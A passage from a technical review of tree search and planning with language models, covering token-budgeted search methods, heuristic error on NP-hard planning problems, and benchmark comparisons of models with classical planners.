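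Their search, Budget-Guided MCTS, keeps track of ρ, the fraction of the budget left, and uses it in three ways. It multiplies the exploration term by ρ, so with a quarter of the budget left this term counts a quarter as much. It gives unfinished states a bonus that grows with depth and as the budget runs out. And it compares existing branches with the option of opening a new one, whose score is

average score of the existing branches + ρ × variance of their scores

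Disagreement among the branches therefore encourages new ones early in the search but has little effect near the end.

The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. MATH here means the hardest problems in a 500-problem set, and AIME means problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of a harder American competition.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | Qwen3 32B, MATH | Qwen3 32B, AIME |
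| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 22.4 | 3.3 | 49.3 | 10.0 | 73.1 | 26.7 |
| Iterative correction | 24.5 | 3.0 | 49.3 | 8.9 | 74.4 | 22.8 |
| Re-ranking | 42.7 | 4.8 | 66.6 | 16.7 | 76.5 | 28.5 |
| Plain Monte Carlo tree search | 39.0 | 6.7 | 64.5 | 16.3 | 75.8 | 27.8 |
| Budget-Guided MCTS | 43.4 | 8.7 | 69.1 | 17.6 | 79.8 | 31.1 |

Plain tree search lost to re-ranking in five of the six columns. The budget-guided version won in all six, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The AIME set has 60 problems, so a 3.9-point lead there is about two problems. Iterative correction gained little over a single answer and lowered accuracy on AIME for all three models.

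The limit counted only the tokens that the main model wrote, not input tokens or the compute used by the evaluator, a separate 7-billion-parameter model. Tree search uses the evaluator on unfinished steps as well as final answers, so it probably used more compute relative to re-ranking than the equal budgets suggest. This matters most where the lead was under a point.

Miyamoto and colleagues also tried 120 physics questions, using an evaluator that had access to the reference answers. The evaluator scored each partial solution by completing it five times and calculating the share of completions that matched the reference answer. Plain tree search now beat repeated sampling, by 23.7% to 14.7% with Qwen2.5 and by 32.6% to 24.0% with Qwen3. This fits the pattern in Chen and colleagues' simulations, but no real user could supply such an evaluator without already knowing the answer.

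### Budgets that a search cannot use

In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) looked at why extra tokens often fail to help. They ran two Tree-of-Thought methods, DPTS and SSDP, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using budgets of 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 output tokens. DPTS is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and SSDP saves tokens by merging partial solutions with similar meanings.

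DPTS often failed to reach a final answer when it had few tokens. With the 8-billion-parameter model and 3,000 tokens, it reached one, right or wrong, on only 26.0% of a set of 500 math problems. With 10,000 tokens, it did so on 68.8%. Until the search has completed enough solutions, its value estimates are mostly noise, and it uses tokens to start many solutions.

Even on the easier GSM8K problems, DPTS with 3,000 tokens produced no answer to about a third of the questions. In Ugadiarov and colleagues' work, 32 complete GSM8K answers took about 3,500 tokens in total. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a small token budget is clearly enough for many direct answers to such questions.

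SSDP found answers quickly, reaching one on 67.4% of the 500 problems with a limit of 3,000 tokens. But it used only about 2,000 tokens on average, whatever the limit. When it merges two partial solutions, it permanently discards the unexplored continuations of one of them, so it eventually has nothing left to expand. On GSM8K with the smaller model, this ended the search on 1,308 of 1,319 problems at the lowest budget, and a larger budget made almost no difference.

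SSDP merges two steps when their similarity exceeds 0.75. Mahila and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent different ideas with more similar numbers, so the same threshold merges too many steps. Raising the budget without changing the threshold brings no benefit. The experiments did not include repeated sampling, so they show how searches waste a budget but not which method would use it best.

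### Levin tree search

Many searches use half their calls to score steps that the model has just written. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, avoid these calls by using the probabilities that the model already computes when it writes each step. Their method adapts Levin tree search, an algorithm from 2018. It always expands the state with the lowest value of

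g(s) / π(s)

where *g* is the number of steps so far and π is the product of their probabilities.

In the three-block example, suppose the model gives "B onto C" a probability of 0.6, "C to the table" 0.3 and "C onto B" 0.1. The costs are 1.7, 3.3 and 10, so the program expands the wrong move first. If the model then splits its probability evenly between taking B off again and an illegal move, each continuation has π = 0.3 and a cost of 2/0.3, or 6.7. The program therefore turns to "C to the table", which has a cost of 3.3, whereas a depth-first search could have continued down the first branch.

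The method also limits how long the search can take. If the first correct move has probability 0.3 and the next two have probability 0.9 each, the whole plan has probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243. Its depth divided by its probability is 3/0.243, or 12.3. Every state expanded before the program reaches a finished plan has a depth of at most 12.3 times its probability. The probabilities of the separate branches add up to at most 1, so their combined length is at most 12.3, and the program expands at most 12 states before it reaches a finished plan.

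This guarantee covers the time to reach some finished plan, which may be wrong. It also weakens when the model gives a necessary move a low probability. If "C to the table" had a probability of 0.003, the limit based on the correct plan would rise from 12 to 1,234 expansions. The program samples only three continuations per state, so the tree would probably not include that move.

Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin search with depth-first search on three tasks, counting each evaluation call toward the budget. They set the budget so that depth-first search could always finish. With Llama 3.1 8B, Levin search solved 28.6% of four-step Blocksworld problems, against 19.0% for depth-first search. On PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step logic, it scored 70.4% against 49.0%.

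The third task, sorting five numbers by swaps, helps show whether Levin search gained from avoiding evaluation calls or from a better search order. On this task, depth-first search also used the model's probabilities, so neither method needed evaluation calls. Levin search gained 0 to 5 points across four models, compared with 3 to 21 on PrOntoQA. The tasks differ in other ways, but this suggests that avoiding evaluation calls mattered at least as much as the better search order. Pendurkar and Sharon also tested beam search, which did well on the easiest Blocksworld problems but used too much of the budget on longer ones. They did not test re-ranking or Monte Carlo tree search.

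### Spending less where the options agree

In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute that existing searches use by cutting repetition. They found that in a beam search on GSM8K, most pairs of continuations from the same state had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical. Such continuations also led to fewer distinct answers.

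The program measures how much the candidate next steps differ, using numbers the model has already computed for the text. If the steps differ enough, the search proceeds as usual. If they are nearly the same, the program keeps only the best two of the four and generates two continuations of each instead of four, so the search adds four new steps rather than the 16 that full expansion would produce.

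The largest saving was with Qwen3-32B on MATH-500. Monte Carlo tree search used 134,470 tokens per problem and reached 88% accuracy, while the adjusted version used 14,120 and reached 89%. For beam search with GPT-4o on the same problems, tokens fell by 40%, from 37,980 to 22,760, and accuracy went from 68% to 67%. With REBASE on a set of AIME problems, the saving was about 4%.

Using fewer tokens can change which search is the better choice. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, beam search scored 57.0% using 11,900 tokens, while Monte Carlo tree search scored 61.4% using 21,650. The adjusted version also scored 61.4% but used 11,020 tokens, so it beat beam search with slightly fewer tokens.

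Huang and colleagues also report gains for beam search on Blocksworld, from 18.9% to 24.3% with Llama and from 62.2% to 67.6% with Qwen3. These percentages fit a test of 37 problems, so each gain would be two problems. Agreement among the candidate moves also doesn't prove they are right. If the model proposes the same bad move four times in different words, the program treats the step as settled and searches less for an alternative.

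### No matched test against reasoning models

None of these studies compares a tree search with a reasoning model given the same number of tokens. Qwen3-32B can reason at length before answering, but Miyamoto and colleagues turned this mode off because it used up much of the output budget. The Blocksworld comparison with DeepSeek-R1 did not match the budgets either.

The results above don't carry over easily to reasoning models. A budget of 30,000 tokens covers many short answers from an ordinary model but perhaps only a few long ones from a reasoning model. Re-ranking would then have few candidates to choose from, and a search would need a sensible place to branch. A reasoning model can also correct some of its own mistakes before it finishes, which reduces how much an outside controller could help.

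Search may still help such models during training. *TreeRL* (2025) reports that tree search produced more diverse and more effective responses than independent sampling with the same inference compute, and uses those responses for reinforcement learning. The developer then does most of the searching, and users can ask the trained model for a single answer.

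## What happens on NP-hard problems?

A search controller doesn't reduce the number of possible partial plans. If every state has *b* successors and a plan takes *d* steps, the bottom level of the tree has b^d states. With three successors and 20 steps, that is almost 3.5 billion. A closed list removes duplicates, but in most planning problems the number of distinct states grows exponentially too. To finish in a reasonable time, the program has to rely on its heuristic to skip nearly all of them.

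### A heuristic that is off by one

Pohl proved in 1977 that if the heuristic h is never wrong by more than a fixed amount, the number of states A* expands grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. But the proof assumes a single goal state, a fixed number of successors per state and only one route to each state. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) points out that all the common planning benchmarks break the last assumption.

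They studied A* with an h that equals the true remaining cost minus a small constant. Their first theorem concerns Gripper, a task in which a robot with two arms carries *n* balls from one room to another. The number of reachable states is

S = 2 × (2^n + 2n × 2^(n − 1) + n(n − 1) × 2^(n − 2))

If the heuristic h is too low by 1 and there are at least three balls, A* must expand at least S/2 − 3 of the S states when the number of balls, *n*, is even, and at least S − 3 when *n* is odd. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps, and A* must expand at least 5,046,269 of the 10,092,544 states. Once the error reaches 3, A* must expand almost every state, as it would with no heuristic.

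To see why, let C be the cost of a shortest plan. The robot can take the balls in any order, so with an even number of balls about half of all states lie on some shortest plan. For each of these states, g plus the true remaining cost is C, so an h that is 1 too low makes f equal to C − 1. A finished plan has an f of C. A* always expands the state with the lowest f, so it must expand all of those states before it returns a plan.

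Gripper itself is easy, because with an even number of balls, any plan that carries two balls on every trip is as short as possible. A planner that accepts any valid plan solved all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, while neither of two leading optimal planners of the time could solve more than eight. Helmert and Röger explain that optimal planners spend their effort proving that no shorter plan exists. A program that treats the balls as interchangeable avoids this effort and can solve Gripper tasks of any size in polynomial time.

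Low-cost actions can make the search even longer. Suppose h is 1 too low in one part of the tree, where each action costs 0.1 and h doesn't fall along the way. The program can go ten actions deep before f has risen by 1. With three successors per state, there are up to 59,049 states at that depth.

For NP-hard problems, probably no fast heuristic can always come within a constant of the true remaining cost. Helmert and Röger cite a proof that P would equal NP if one could do so for any of the problems that are NP-hard to optimise among the benchmarks from the first four international planning competitions.

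Language models don't escape this limit by reasoning at length. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) cites a result about transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. If the length of a transformer's reasoning can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, the problems it can solve are exactly those with polynomial-time algorithms. So unless P equals NP, such a model can't supply an almost perfect heuristic for every instance, though it may still estimate well on the instances people actually have.

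### One model call per state

Helmert and Röger also give a Blocksworld example. A tower of *n* blocks has to be rebuilt with its top block at the bottom and the others in the same order as before. The shortest plan takes 2n − 2 moves. While the tower is apart, the program can put the removed blocks in separate piles or on top of one another without making the plan longer. The number of ways to divide *k* blocks into piles is the Bell number B(k), which grows exponentially. With an h that is 1 too low, A* must expand at least

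4 × (B(0) + B(1) + … + B(n − 3)) + 3 × B(n − 2) + 1

states. The table converts this into model calls, at one call per state. It uses the two seconds and roughly half a cent per call from the earlier cost example, and assumes that a compiled planner expands 100,000 states a second.

| Blocks | States A* must expand | Time with model calls | Cost of model calls | Time, compiled planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
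| 5 | 32 | 1 minute | $0.15 | under 0.001 seconds |
| 8 | 914 | 30 minutes | $4.34 | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 | 17,045 | 9.5 hours | $81 | 0.2 seconds |
| 13 | 2,605,383 | 60 days | $12,400 | 26 seconds |
| 15 | 103,071,652 | 6.5 years | $490,000 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 2.4 trillion | 154,000 years | $11.5 billion | 281 days |

In one hour, the search with model calls can handle eight blocks. The compiled planner is 200,000 times faster but can handle only 15. Even if the price of a call falls by a factor of 13 every year, as Roodman and Bye estimate for a fixed level of performance, an $81 budget that covers 10 blocks now would take about two years to cover 13.

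These figures apply to a search that has to prove its plan is the shortest. A controller that stops at the first valid plan can finish much sooner, and Gupta and Nau's procedure solves this puzzle in the minimum number of moves without search. Having the proposer suggest fewer actions also saves calls. With two suggestions per state instead of three, the bottom level of the 20-step tree shrinks from 3.5 billion states to about a million. But if the two suggestions include a suitable action 95% of the time, the chance of that happening at all 20 steps is only 36%.

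### Knapsacks, round trips and graph colouring

Duchnowski and colleagues tested language models on three NP-hard problems. The knapsack problem is to pick the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The graph colouring problem is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible, so that no two connected points share a colour.

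Duchnowski and colleagues wrote each instance in several ways. The textbook version uses the standard terms, while a "costumed" version describes an everyday situation with the same numbers. Graph colouring, for example, becomes planning as few birthday parties as possible without inviting two former partners to the same one. An inverted version reverses a rule, so that points that are *not* connected need different colours. The researchers changed the data to match the reversed rule, so the correct answer and the difficulty stayed the same.

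The models either answered directly or wrote Python code that stated the problem as an integer linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear function of whole-number variables under linear constraints. The code then called Gurobi, a commercial solver that finds exact optima. For comparison, Duchnowski and colleagues also ran greedy rules, which make the best-looking choice at each step and never reconsider it. For the round trip, the greedy rule is to go to the nearest unvisited city.

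The table gives the percentage of 150 random instances solved optimally. GPT-4o's direct answers used one worked example and step-by-step reasoning. The costumed rows are averages over three everyday versions. The greedy rules work on the underlying numbers, so the wording doesn't affect them.

| Problem and wording | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o with solver | DeepSeek-R1, direct | DeepSeek-R1 with solver | Greedy rule |
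| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colouring, textbook | 60.0 | 56.0 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Colouring, costumed | 55.3 | 12.2 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Colouring, inverted | 0.7 | 14.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 98.0 |
| Knapsack, textbook | 50.0 | 89.3 | 62.7 | 98.0 | 75.3 |
| Knapsack, costumed | 47.8 | 81.8 | 62.4 | 99.3 | 75.3 |
| Knapsack, inverted | 45.3 | 88.7 | 67.3 | 98.7 | 75.3 |
| Round trip, textbook | 37.3 | 86.0 | 34.7 | 82.0 | 30.7 |
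| Round trip, costumed | 28.2 | 48.9 | 22.7 | 76.4 | 30.7 |
| Round trip, inverted | 28.0 | 75.3 | 28.0 | 71.3 | 30.7 |

These instances are tiny. The largest round trips have nine cities, which allow 20,160 tours if distances are the same in both directions. A compiled program can check all of them in a fraction of a second. Checking them with one two-second model call per tour would take about 11 hours.

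With OPRO, a method that repeatedly prompts a model for better solutions, GPT-4o solved every textbook round trip with five cities but only 36% of those with nine. OPRO used up to 80 calls per instance, which could in principle cover all 12 possible tours of five cities but at most 0.4% of the tours of nine.

DeepSeek-R1 had a similar problem when it searched in its own text. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of its failed direct answers and found that 93 had run out of tokens before settling on a solution. The model often listed as many candidate solutions as it could and checked each several times.

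The solver avoids this because the model only has to translate the problem, and the translation's length grows in proportion to the description's. Gurobi does the hard combinatorial work in compiled code. Translation was GPT-4o's weak point. Its accuracy with the solver fell from 86.0% to 48.9% when the round-trip problem was described in everyday terms, and it solved fewer than 5% of textbook colourings with 12 and 15 points. R1 translated much more reliably. Of 100 sampled R1 failures with the solver, 41 had extra text after the answer, which broke the required format, 32 had Python errors, and 20 had mistakes in copying the problem, such as missing connections.

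The poor results on inverted colouring are harder to explain. The models probably made few of these errors by overlooking the word "not" and solving the ordinary problem, since across the three problems, only 10% of GPT-4o's wrong step-by-step answers to inverted versions would have been right for the ordinary version.

To see how much the models depended on easy instances, Duchnowski and colleagues built a second set from instances that the greedy rules failed to solve optimally. GPT-4o's direct accuracy on the textbook versions dropped from 60.0% to 25.0% for colouring, from 50.0% to 14.7% for knapsacks and from 37.3% to 20.7% for round trips. With the solver, its accuracy stayed between 60% and 92%. Duchnowski and colleagues take these results as further evidence that the models mainly follow a greedy strategy when they answer directly. That is plausible for knapsacks and round trips,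 but the second colouring set also leaves out the smallest graphs, which may account for part of the drop.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes from this study that language models do poorly on hard optimisation problems across domains, even with a symbolic solver. But in the study, R1 with Gurobi solved at least 98% of knapsack problems in every wording, which contradicts the claim about solvers, at least for knapsacks. All the models in the study are also old now.

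### Long Blocksworld plans without a controller

Newer models can write very long plans on their own. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules of Blocksworld, one solved example and a problem. The model had no search controller, but it could reason in text before answering.

The comparison included two classical planners, LAMA and A* with LM-Cut, each limited to 60 seconds. LAMA looks for any valid plan and doesn't guarantee a short one. Because LM-Cut is an admissible heuristic, A* returns a shortest plan if it finishes. The table shows how many instances each method solved.

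| Set of problems | Instances | Gemini, valid plan | Gemini, shortest plan | LAMA | A* with LM-Cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number and height of towers and number of goal blocks all grow | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| One goal block in each tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| One goal block, very tall towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Two goal blocks in each tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

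Goal blocks are the ones that have to end up in a new tower. With one in each tower, LAMA stopped at 24 goal blocks, while Gemini found a shortest plan of 766 steps for a problem with 104. (A move takes two steps here, one to pick up the block and one to put it down.)

Bohnet and colleagues state that Gemini tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision". In two of the four sets, every valid plan was a shortest plan. But Gemini failed on more than half the instances in every set. In the set with one goal block per tower, five of its 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, one of them by 70% (456 steps instead of 268).

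According to the paper's discussion of that set, the model solved 21% of instances optimally, which matches the nine out of 43 in the appendix. The discussion also gives a success rate of about 58% for this set and the one with two goal blocks per tower, but the appendix gives 33% and 36%.

### Why these instances are easier than they look

Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard in general, but Bohnet and colleagues chose instances whose shortest length follows from a formula. With one goal block per tower, it is

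2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

In the simplest problem of the first set, block b3 has to go onto b16. Seven blocks lie on b3 and three on b16. The shortest plan moves these ten blocks to the table and then b3 onto b16, without moving any block twice. That makes 11 moves of two steps each, or 22 steps.

Gupta and Nau showed that the NP-hardness of Blocksworld comes entirely from deadlocks, in which blocks stand in each other's way and at least one has to go to the table temporarily. Suppose A is on B and B is on C, while D is on E. The goal is one tower with A on E and E on B, and another with D on C. A can't move onto E until D has left, and D can't move onto C until A and B have left. Moving A to the table first allows a five-move plan. Moving D there first leads to a six-move plan, because A still has to make a temporary move to clear B.

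These choices make the problem NP-hard when many deadlocks overlap. Without deadlocks, Gupta and Nau's simple procedure always finds a shortest plan in time that grows at most with the cube of the problem's size.

The DeepMind instances contain no deadlocks, because every block that has to move can go straight to its final position. This is true even with two goal blocks per tower, where the formula for the shortest plan still counts one move for each misplaced block. The study therefore doesn't test whether Gemini can solve the NP-hard part of Blocksworld.

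The failure of A* with LM-Cut isn't evidence that the instances are hard either. We would expect this failure from Helmert and Röger's argument, because the program can clear the towers in any order and put the removed blocks in many places without making the plan longer. An enormous number of states therefore lie on shortest plans, and A* has to expand most of them if its heuristic is even slightly too low.

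Gemini's token use also suggests that it wasn't searching. Successful runs used about 47 thinking tokens per step of the shortest plan, so the 766-step plan would have taken about 36,000. In an exhaustive search, token use would have grown exponentially with problem size. The summaries of the model's reasoning describe a simple routine: find a goal block, list everything on top of it, move those blocks to the table, and go on to the next. Bohnet and colleagues likewise conclude that the model carries out an algorithm step by step.

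The routine worked less well with two goal blocks per tower. Thirteen of Gemini's 18 valid plans were 20% to 46% longer than necessary, mostly by about 25% to 35%. LAMA found the shortest possible plans for the problems with eight and ten towers, where Gemini's plans were 31% and 25% too long. LAMA's plans were longer than Gemini's from 12 to 20 towers, and LAMA found no plans for problems with more than 20.

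Sixty seconds is a short limit for LAMA. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gave it 30 minutes on a different set of Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 477 blocks. LAMA solved 28 of the 45 tasks, and its longest plan had 1,194 steps.

Programs written for Blocksworld do far better than either planner. Slaney and Thiébaux report in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* that their programs handle ten thousand blocks in a second, with plans at most twice the shortest length and usually much closer to it. In *Blocks World*, they report that their optimal solver, BWOPT, handles up to about 150 blocks. BWOPT could compute the shortest plan lengths for a test on problems with many deadlocks, which would show whether a model's plans stay short when the right temporary moves are hard to choose.

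### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues tested models on a wider range of problems and did not ask for the shortest plan. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. The classical planners ran for up to 30 minutes on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory.

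An early version of *The 2025 planning performance of frontier large language models* found that GPT-5 performed as well as LAMA. The revised version adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, the planner that won the 2023 competition's track for finding any valid plan. The last column shows Gemini's results when random strings replaced all the names in the task.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
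| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
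| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

The totals depend heavily on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. The model did much worse than the planners on Rovers, where several vehicles must share the work, and on Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them.

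Random names hurt older models more. GPT-5 fell from 205 tasks to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14. In four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, Gemini often recognised the original problem from its structure, so its training on those puzzles may have helped. It never recognised the other four domains, but it solved only seven fewer tasks there than with the normal names. When the DeepMind study removed all mention of blocks and towers from its problems, Gemini 3 Pro found 14 shortest plans instead of 16 on the set where everything grows. Newer models therefore seem much less sensitive to wording than those Duchnowski and colleagues tested, although the tasks differ.

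In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the easy procedure of first putting every block on the table. Corrêa and colleagues leave optimal planning to future work and think classical planners have a decisive advantage in it.

The models also need far more computation than classical planners, which typically solve these tasks within seconds on a single core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on one task. With the same number of output tokens, the search in the earlier cost example could make 655 calls of 100 tokens each. At one call per state, that isn't enough for A* to rebuild the eight-block tower above with a heuristic that is off by one.

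Since VAL detects every invalid plan, one can run classical planners first and ask the model only when they fail. The third planner tested was DecStar, which won the competition's speed track. Using the best of the three planners in each domain solves 253 of the 360 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved. With the model as a fallback, the total would be at least 282.

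## How do errors in the model's judgement lead a search to a local optimum?

An error in any of four places can make a search miss a better plan. The model may never propose an action that the better plan requires, or it may propose the action but underrate it. The controller may discard a partial plan before its value becomes clear. Or the system may misread the current state and plan from the wrong one. Changing the search algorithm helps with only some of these errors.

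### A knapsack with three items

Suppose a knapsack has a capacity of 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 12, while B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 9. A greedy rule that picks the highest value per unit of weight takes A first, because A's ratio is 2.0 and the others' is 1.8. That leaves 4 units of capacity, too little for either remaining item, so the rule stops at a value of 12. Packing B and C instead fills the knapsack and is worth 18.

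The greedy answer is a local optimum. Removing A or swapping it for one other item lowers the value, and only replacing it with both B and C raises it. Each of the four failures can lead a search to this answer:

| Failure | In the knapsack | What would fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never proposed | The model never suggests C | New proposals, or code that lists every item |
| Underrated | The model expects a knapsack that starts with B to end up worth 10, not 18 | A better estimate, or a search that continues after finding A |
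| Pruned too early | The program compares the values so far, 12 and 9, and keeps only A | Keeping more partial plans |
| State misread | After packing B, the model thinks 4 units of space are left | Code that adds up the weights |

In the second row, B stays on the program's list, but the program stops because A looks better. In the third row, the scores are accurate, since A is worth more than B so far, but the program deletes B before C can be added. The two failures often occur together, because a program usually deletes the plans that the evaluator underrates.

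Misreading the state can also make a plan look better than it is. If the model overestimates the remaining capacity as 5 units after packing A, it adds B and reports a value of 21. That beats the true optimum, but the items weigh 11 together and don't fit.

A beam search of width two fixes the pruning failure. After the first round it keeps A and one of the other two, say B. Nothing fits alongside A, but C fits alongside B, so the search finds 18. But if an item D with a weight of 6 and a value of 11 is added, the search keeps A and D, drops B and C, and ends at 12 again. It then needs a width of three to find 18.

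No controller can repair the first failure. If the model never proposes C, the program can build only two plans, A alone and B alone. A*, Monte Carlo tree search and a search through every proposed combination all return 12, even with a perfect evaluator.

### Listing the actions the model left out

For a knapsack problem, code can list every item that still fits. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, build this kind of listing into a search method called SEAL-C. The program first explores the next states the model suggests. If they don't lead to a solution, it adds all the legal next states the model left out. Good suggestions save time, and the complete list means that a missing suggestion no longer rules out a solution.

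With GPT-4o-mini, SEAL-C solved every problem in the Game of 24 and Blocksworld tests, at all difficulty levels, and examined far fewer states than brute force. But when the model's suggestions are bad, the program has to work through the full list of actions, and the number of states again grows exponentially. The method also requires rules from which code can list every legal action, which is impossible for a task like choosing the next sentence of an argument.

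The same paper gives some evidence of how much poor checking contributes to these failures. Lin and colleagues ran an ordinary beam search with and without a rule-based verifier and averaged the results over three models. The verifier raised the success rate from 54% to 79% on the Game of 24 and from 45% to 90% on small crosswords. Both versions scored zero on Blocksworld, so something other than checking must have made the search fail there, but we can't tell from the averages whether the model failed to propose the right moves or the beam dropped them.

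### What a greedy choice can cost

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that a language model reasoning step by step behaves like the greedy rule, which takes the action *a* with the highest score û(s, a) in each state *s*. They prove three propositions about such choices.

A greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If the scores rank action *a* above action *b* in some state, then for any number M there is an environment in which the greedy rule gets a total reward of 0 and another policy gets at least M. In one such environment, *a* leads to a dead end and *b* leads to a state where the next action gives a reward of M.

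According to the second proposition, a wider beam does not always help. For a beam of width B, the proof uses B + 1 decoy actions with a score of 1 and one good action with a score of 0. The decoys fill the beam, so the program drops the good action after the first step and never reaches its reward. The same thing happened to the beam of width two in item D.

The third proposition is that one step of lookahead can be enough. In the environment from the first proof, a program that simulates one action beyond the current choice sees the reward M after *b* and chooses correctly. In the knapsack, looking one item ahead gives 12 for A and 18 for B. (The paper isn't consistent about what counts as one step. The proof adds up the rewards of two actions, but an appendix defines lookahead of depth 1 as counting only the first. By that definition, *a* and *b* tie at zero and the program picks the wrong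 one.)

These propositions describe worst cases, in which the environment is chosen after the scores. They don't estimate how often real tasks have this structure. The greedy rule would be optimal if û(s, a) were the true value of the best plan that starts with *a*, so the loss in the first proposition comes from wrong scores. In the second proposition, the number of decoys has to grow with the beam width. For any one problem, a beam as wide as the number of first actions can't drop the right action at the first step.

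The third proposition also changes two things at once. The greedy rule uses the scores û, while the lookahead program uses the true rewards and rules for moving between states. The proof doesn't cover a language model that simulates the next step itself and may misjudge that step too.

Even accurate lookahead can stop too soon. Wang, Wu and colleagues show that if a program looks *k* steps ahead in a task of H steps, it can lose at least

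R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof places every reward one step beyond what the program can see. With 21 steps and a lookahead of three, the program can miss five such rewards.

### The experiments on lookahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested these ideas on questions that a model answers by moving through a database of facts. For example, it might follow a link from a film to its director, and then another to the director's birthplace. Each question came with a part of the database that was guaranteed to contain a path to the answer.

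The table compares step-by-step choice, a beam of width eight, a two-step lookahead and FLARE, the paper's own method. FLARE is a Monte Carlo tree search that simulates paths up to three steps long, has the model compare whole paths, then takes one step and searches again. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent on three question sets, averaged over four models and two agent frameworks. A trap is a first step that scores well but leads away from the answer.

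| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose the trap | Recovered after first error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

The order of the methods is the same on all three sets. The last two columns need more caution because Wang, Wu and colleagues picked the traps from the actions with the highest step-by-step scores, so a method that relies on those scores will necessarily choose them often. These columns also can't cover the same questions as the accuracy figures. If beam search took the trap 71.9% of the time and recovered from 11.4% of its errors, it could answer at most about 36% of the questions correctly. The trap figures probably come from a harder subset.

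Fixing the first step was a better test of cause and effect. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the step-by-step, beam and lookahead methods did about equally well, and when they forced the trap, all three failed. The first choice therefore matters greatly in this task. But the paths are short, typically one or two links in WebQSP and two to four in CWQ, so the plans tested are much shorter than the paper's title suggests.

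FLARE also limits the search to eight proposed actions per state, which risks leaving out the right one. But the limit saved a lot of computation on these questions. FLARE scored 74.9% with 21,000 tokens, and without the limit it needed 61,000 tokens to do as well.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, FLARE solved 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 61.3% for a step-by-step agent. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without external search, which is less than one task behind FLARE on 200 tasks. This comparison suggests that training can enable reasoning to achieve much of what planning does, although Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that reasoning is not planning.

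### When averages hide the best plan

Monte Carlo tree search looks more than one step ahead, since each rollout can run to the end of a plan. In the knapsack, one rollout from B packs C, the only item that still fits, and earns 18. But because the search averages its rollouts, it can underrate a first step with only one excellent continuation for a very long time.

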